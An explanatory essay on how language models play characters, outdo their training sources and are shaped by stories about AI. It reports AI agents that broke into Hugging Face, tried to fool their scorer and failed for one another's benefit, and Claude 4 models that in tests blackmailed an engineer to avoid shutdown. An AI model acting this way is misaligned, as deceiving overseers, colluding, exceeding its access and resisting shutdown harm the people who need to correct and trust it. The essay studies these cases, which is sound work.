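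Cotra and Mowshowitz disagree less than they seem to, because they are comparing the incident with different expectations. Cotra had a particular account of this incident in mind, and it was wrong. Mowshowitz is thinking of general kinds of behaviour that people had discussed for years. Cotra had foreseen one of these in a 2022 essay about an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex by rewarding it for good results. Alex learns to do whatever earns a high score, including deceiving the people who score it. The July agents' interest in fooling their scorer fits that story well, but their willingness to fail for one another's benefit doesn't fit an agent that cares only about its own score.

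Mowshowitz's comparison would be stronger if he had made it before the events. Writers have imagined AI systems that betray one another as well as ones that cooperate, so whatever the agents did would have resembled some earlier story. A successful prediction would have had to rule out some of the things these agents might have done. Language models also learn from stories about AI, so their behavior could resemble a story even if its author had no foresight. Mowshowitz adds that if someone had posted the events as fiction, readers would have dismissed them as too neat. Readers can therefore be wrong both when they find a story plausible and when they don't.

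The findings about motives are also less certain than the fact of the break-in. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search records far too large for three people to read. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to one week of the agents' activity. Hjalmar Wijk, another investigator, said the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

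The incident supplies part of what a lower-bound inference usually lacks, because someone who writes a scenario in which separate agents join forces against their makers' wishes can now point to a real case. The writer would still have to be careful about giving the agents a motive, since Cotra guessed the wrong motive even though she already knew about the break-in.

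## Language models that play cleverer characters and learn from stories about AI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on language models. Developers train a language model on a huge amount of human writing to continue text, and then usually train it further to act as an assistant. The writing includes novels and forecasts about superior minds, and users can ask the model to play such a mind. Users can therefore give a language model the same task as an author writing a genius, and the model may also come to resemble characters that authors have written.

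### How a model produces characters

Suppose a document opens with a complaint about a broken boiler. To continue it well, a model has to account for who seems to be writing. A furious tenant will probably threaten to stop paying rent, while a solicitor will cite the lease. Developers can use the same ability to build a chatbot by giving the model the opening of a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant and having it write the assistant's lines.

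In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues distinguished the simulator, which is the model together with the procedure that picks each next word, from the simulacra, which are the characters it produces. The simulator is in one sense far more powerful than any of its characters, since they exist only through it. On this account, users who coax a chatbot into making threats have not uncovered its true self, because "it is role-play all the way down". Shanahan and colleagues added that this may be little comfort if the character can send emails, since a character that only plays at acting for itself can still do real harm.

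In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) proposed that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They compare the language model to an actor or author whose characters draw on both real and fictional people. If this is right, people can partly predict an assistant's behavior by thinking about its psychology as they would about a person's.

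It would also mean that Vinge's Law applies to the assistant, with the model as its author. The assistant couldn't be much cleverer than the model, but the model might be playing an assistant less clever than itself.

### Does it help to ask for a genius?

A model that has learned only to continue text won't necessarily give the best answer it can. After a hard question on an amateur forum, the most likely continuation may be a confident mistake, even if the model could have completed a textbook's answer correctly. Telling it that a brilliant physicist is replying might get it to use knowledge it otherwise wouldn't. People benefited similarly when they made a second guess as someone they disagree with, though just thinking about professors did not improve students' trivia scores.

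Developers have already trained modern assistants to answer well, so such an instruction can improve their answers less. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* describes *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School study of expert roles. The researchers gave six models nearly 200 doctoral-level questions from one test and 300 similarly demanding ones from another, covering science, engineering and law. Some prompts told the model it was an expert in the subject. Others told it that it was an expert in something else, a layperson or a child. The expert roles didn't consistently improve accuracy. The few gains were small and limited to particular models, and even giving physics questions to a "physics expert" made little difference.

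Asking for a toddler's answers did lower accuracy, in four of the six models. Models assigned the wrong kind of expertise sometimes refused to answer, in some cases more than 10 times in 25 attempts. As with Charlie's early reports, playing someone who knows less is easier than playing someone who knows more, and telling a model it is an expert doesn't give it new knowledge.

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested 20 models on seven sets of questions and compared expert roles, such as mathematician or literacy specialist, with two ordinary prompts, one of which told the model to think step by step. The role prompts beat the better of the ordinary prompts in about two-thirds of cases. The largest gain was Gemma 3's, from 23 to 67 per cent on a set of algebra problems.

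This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Khan and colleagues reported only the best role and wording for each model and set of questions. For most of the models, they tried two roles in three positions within the prompt, so they were comparing six role prompts with two ordinary ones. If the eight prompts differed only by luck, a role prompt would come first 75 per cent of the time.

Gemma's score probably leapt because the model could already do much of the algebra but, without a role, had given its answers in a form that the scoring program misread. The algebra problems had five possible answers, so guessing would score about 20 per cent, and the same model got about 86 per cent on another set of maths problems without any role. Khan and colleagues also didn't test reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

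*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that expert roles usually helped or made no statistically significant difference. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the larger models, improved on 37 per cent of the tasks when its role closely matched the question. Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22 per cent of them when its role was very narrow. Irrelevant details could affect scores more than expertise did, and in the worst cases telling a model its name or favourite colour lowered its score by almost 30 percentage points.

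Giving a language model an expert role changes how its answers sound more reliably than it changes whether they are right. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles, and had another model score the answers out of five. When the researchers matched the role carefully to each question, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92. Clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, and accuracy hardly changed, from 4.05 to about 4.0. Someone who judged the answers by depth alone might think they came from a better mind, much as readers of fiction do when an equation in the story amazes a room of engineers.

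Playing several characters may help a model more than playing one clever character. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) examines models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. It argues that these models reason better because they simulate a debate between perspectives with different personalities and expertise, and that longer computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. None of the debaters needs to be cleverer than the model. They may help it as the argumentative uncle helped the guesser.

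### How imitation can beat its sources

Asking a model to play a cleverer character at most brings out ability the model already has. If it learned by imitating people, it isn't obvious how it could have become more capable than they are.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess. They trained small language models on games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. The models learned to predict the next move from a written record of the game so far. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and a third on games by players up to 1500. The researchers didn't give the models the rules or label which moves were good. To rate the models, they had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels.

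The first two models reached ratings of about 1500. By the usual formula, a player rated 1500 should take about 95 per cent of the points against one rated 1000, so the first model was far better than any player whose games it was trained on. The third was no better than the best players in its training data.

The models outplayed the players in their training data only at low temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how a model uses the probability it gives each possible move, which estimates how likely a player from its training data would be to make that move. At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves in proportion to these probabilities. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move.

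Suppose that, in some position, each player has a 40 per cent chance of finding the best move and a 10 per cent chance of playing each of six worse ones. A model that learns these figures exactly and plays at a temperature of 1 will also find the best move 40 per cent of the time. If it instead always plays the most likely move, it will find the best one every time. This is equivalent to taking a vote among the players, which the best move wins because their mistakes are split among six others.

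Averaging has the same benefit for numerical estimates. If 100 people make independent guesses that are typically off by 10, too high as often as too low, their average will typically be off by only about 1, because 10/√100 = 1. But if a shared bias also raises every guess by 5, the average will be about 5 too high, however many people take part.

Shared mistakes can make a vote among players worse than a single player's choice. If 40 per cent of players find the best move but 45 per cent make the same mistake, a model that always plays the most likely move will make that mistake every time.

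Zhang and colleagues found that low temperature helped a great deal in a few positions and only slightly in most, as one would expect if weak players often play sensibly and then lose through an occasional blunder. They suggest that the third model gained nothing because the players it learned from made less varied mistakes, and in common positions the players in the higher-rated sets did vary less in their moves. A player rated 1000 may resemble one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 lacks ideas that one rated 2000 has, and voting can't add ideas that hardly any of the voters have.

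The first model was therefore superior in a limited sense. Its sources could find many of its good moves, but less consistently. Zhang and colleagues stress that they have no evidence that this method produces solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways a model could outdo its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew some facts about it and were wrong about the rest. Then they trained models on what the experts wrote. When the experts' mistakes were random, training worked like a vote in which the correct answer usually won. Each expert was right about only 20 per cent of the facts, but a model that learned from 100 of them got more than 80 per cent right.

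Even when people share a mistake, a model can do better than they do if those who know a subject write about it more. Suppose 10 lawyers get a point of law right and 90 other people all make the same mistake about it. If everyone writes one post, 10 posts are right and 90 are wrong, but if each lawyer writes 20, the right posts outnumber the wrong ones by 200 to 90. In the invented world, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew.

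A model may also combine facts that none of its sources had put together. One expert might know that Orla works for Tamsin, and another that Tamsin was born in Vell, but neither knows where Orla's employer was born. After training on 80,000 examples of combined facts, a model answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple shortcut. When it could write down the intermediate step (here, Tamsin's name), it answered more than 60 per cent correctly.

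This comes closest to an idea that appears in none of the sources. But every fact in the answer came from one of them, and Abreu and colleagues note that their account doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

### Asking for a superhuman author

A user might try to get past these limits by asking for better text than any human has written. Suppose she has a model that only predicts text continue from the heading "A Complete Cure for Alzheimer's Disease, by the superintelligence Minerva, 2090". To predict well, the model has to account for where such a page probably came from. Humans wrote the pages like this in its training text, usually as fiction. The most likely continuation is therefore a human's idea of what Minerva would write. It would sound confident and name a few invented enzymes, but it would not contain a cure.

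This could happen even if the model were able to write something better. Suppose it can produce a real cure but assigns a probability of only one in a thousand to such a heading introducing one. If it samples at those odds, it will write fiction 999 times in a thousand. Lowering the temperature, which helped the chess models, would make fiction even more likely.

The user could add evidence that the author is superhuman. If the page began with several correct discoveries that no human had made, a novelist would be an unlikely author. But the user would need to have those discoveries already. Even if the model treated the text as the work of a superior mind, Vinge's Principle would limit how well it could predict the text.

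Evan Hubinger and colleagues argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that to get more out of a predictor used this way, people have to give it a less likely premise, which increases the risk from whatever the model then simulates. For example, if no human could have written a text, an AI might have. A predictor that rated a hostile AI as the most likely author would continue the text as a hostile AI would, even if the predictor had no hostile aims of its own.

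Developers can avoid part of this problem by training models on more than prediction. If they reward a model only for proofs that pass a computer check, it has to produce correct proofs rather than write what a fictional genius might say, and those proofs need not resemble anything an author would have written.

### Stories as causes

Yudkowsky warned against treating a novel as evidence of what AI will do. But a novel in a model's training text may help cause that model's behavior.

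Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a small language model from scratch, changing only the text about AI in the training data. The first version was trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, including stories about villains such as HAL 9000. For the third and fourth, they added invented documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices to the ordinary text, making up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. The AI behaved badly in the third version's documents and well in the fourth's.

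The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 choices between an acceptable action and a harmful one. The harmful action would usually help the AI to get something useful for many goals, such as resources or its own survival. One question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, asks an AI that is designing its successor whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers kept the other 1,503 back to see whether any effect would spread. The models chose the harmful action this often:

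| What the model read | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that spread to situations the documents hadn't covered, while the bad examples had a small effect that didn't spread. A model that chose at random would pick the harmful action 50 per cent of the time, so scores of 45 and 51 per cent may partly reflect guessing. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence that text about AI can improve a model's choices than that frightening stories make them worse. Removing most discussion of AI lowered the rate of harmful choices, which suggests that ordinary text about AI does some harm, but the experiment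 can't show whether novels or research papers are responsible.

All four models then went through the same further training, which used example conversations and comparisons between better and worse answers. Most of the benefit from the documents about well-behaved AI remained. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose harmful actions 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on those documents.

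After further training, the effect of the documents about badly behaved AI reversed, and the model trained on them made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But they also found that some other ways of adding these documents, late in training, left a lasting increase in harmful choices.

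These models were far weaker than current systems, and choosing between two written options is easier than acting in the world. The researchers also trained each version only once and didn't use reinforcement learning, which is now standard in training advanced models.

Anthropic has blamed stories for the behaviour of its own, much larger models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to stop him from shutting them down. The company believes the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (The Next Web, 2026).

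*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains why Anthropic came to think so. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary conversations, whereas the tests let it act on its own, with tools such as email. The researchers think Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave in such stories, most likely from science fiction. In one test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that it had partly stopped playing the character its developers had trained it to play.

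To remedy this, they then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

A remedy can work without addressing the cause of a problem, so its success doesn't prove what the cause was. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced harmful behaviour almost to zero with a small set of conversations in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas. These conversations contained no stories about AI.

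The models' own explanations don't show where their behavior came from either. One model that chose blackmail wrote that its goal was to serve American interests, and that it couldn't do so if the company shut it down. According to the argument for instrumental convergence, an agent could reach that conclusion from its goal alone. The model could also have learned the argument from an essay on AI safety, or the plot from a film.

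### When an AI fits the picture because it learned from it

A story about AI could make itself come true, much as a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can make it fail by leading customers to take out their money. Suppose an author imagines that a cornered AI would resort to blackmail, a model learns from the story, and the model does what the character did when developers put it in a similar situation. The author would have been right about this model without knowing anything about how superior minds behave in general.

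For a story's picture of AI to come true this way, it has to be common or vivid enough in the training text to influence the model. The model also has to connect the character in the story with the one it is playing, and later training has to leave that connection in place. Developers who dislike the picture can add others, as Anthropic did, and another author's picture may then come true instead.

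A story can shape an AI's aims and manners much more easily than its abilities. A model can learn how a deceptive AI behaves from a story in which an AI lies to its makers, but it can't learn to cure cancer from a story in which an AI does so, because the story doesn't contain the cure. An author's picture of an AI might therefore become accurate about what the AI chooses or how it talks without becoming accurate about how it solves problems the author couldn't solve.

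Stories about AI may have less influence on language models as developers rely less on imitation. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so human ideas of genius could not have shaped its play. Language models still start from human text, but reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever earns a reward. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of taking a useful step that would seem bizarre to a person, and each round of training doubles the odds. After ten rounds, the odds would rise from 1:99 to about 10:1, and the model would take the step about 91 per cent of the time, making human writing a poor guide to its behaviour.

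But training can reward only the steps a model tries, so the text it first learned from still affects what it discovers. Some effects of that text also last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the documents about Claude's constitution persisted through reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

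*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* describes debates between different points of view in models already trained with reinforcement learning, another sign that human patterns can survive such training. People can follow these debates, but further training could favour a less familiar way of reasoning if it earned more reward.
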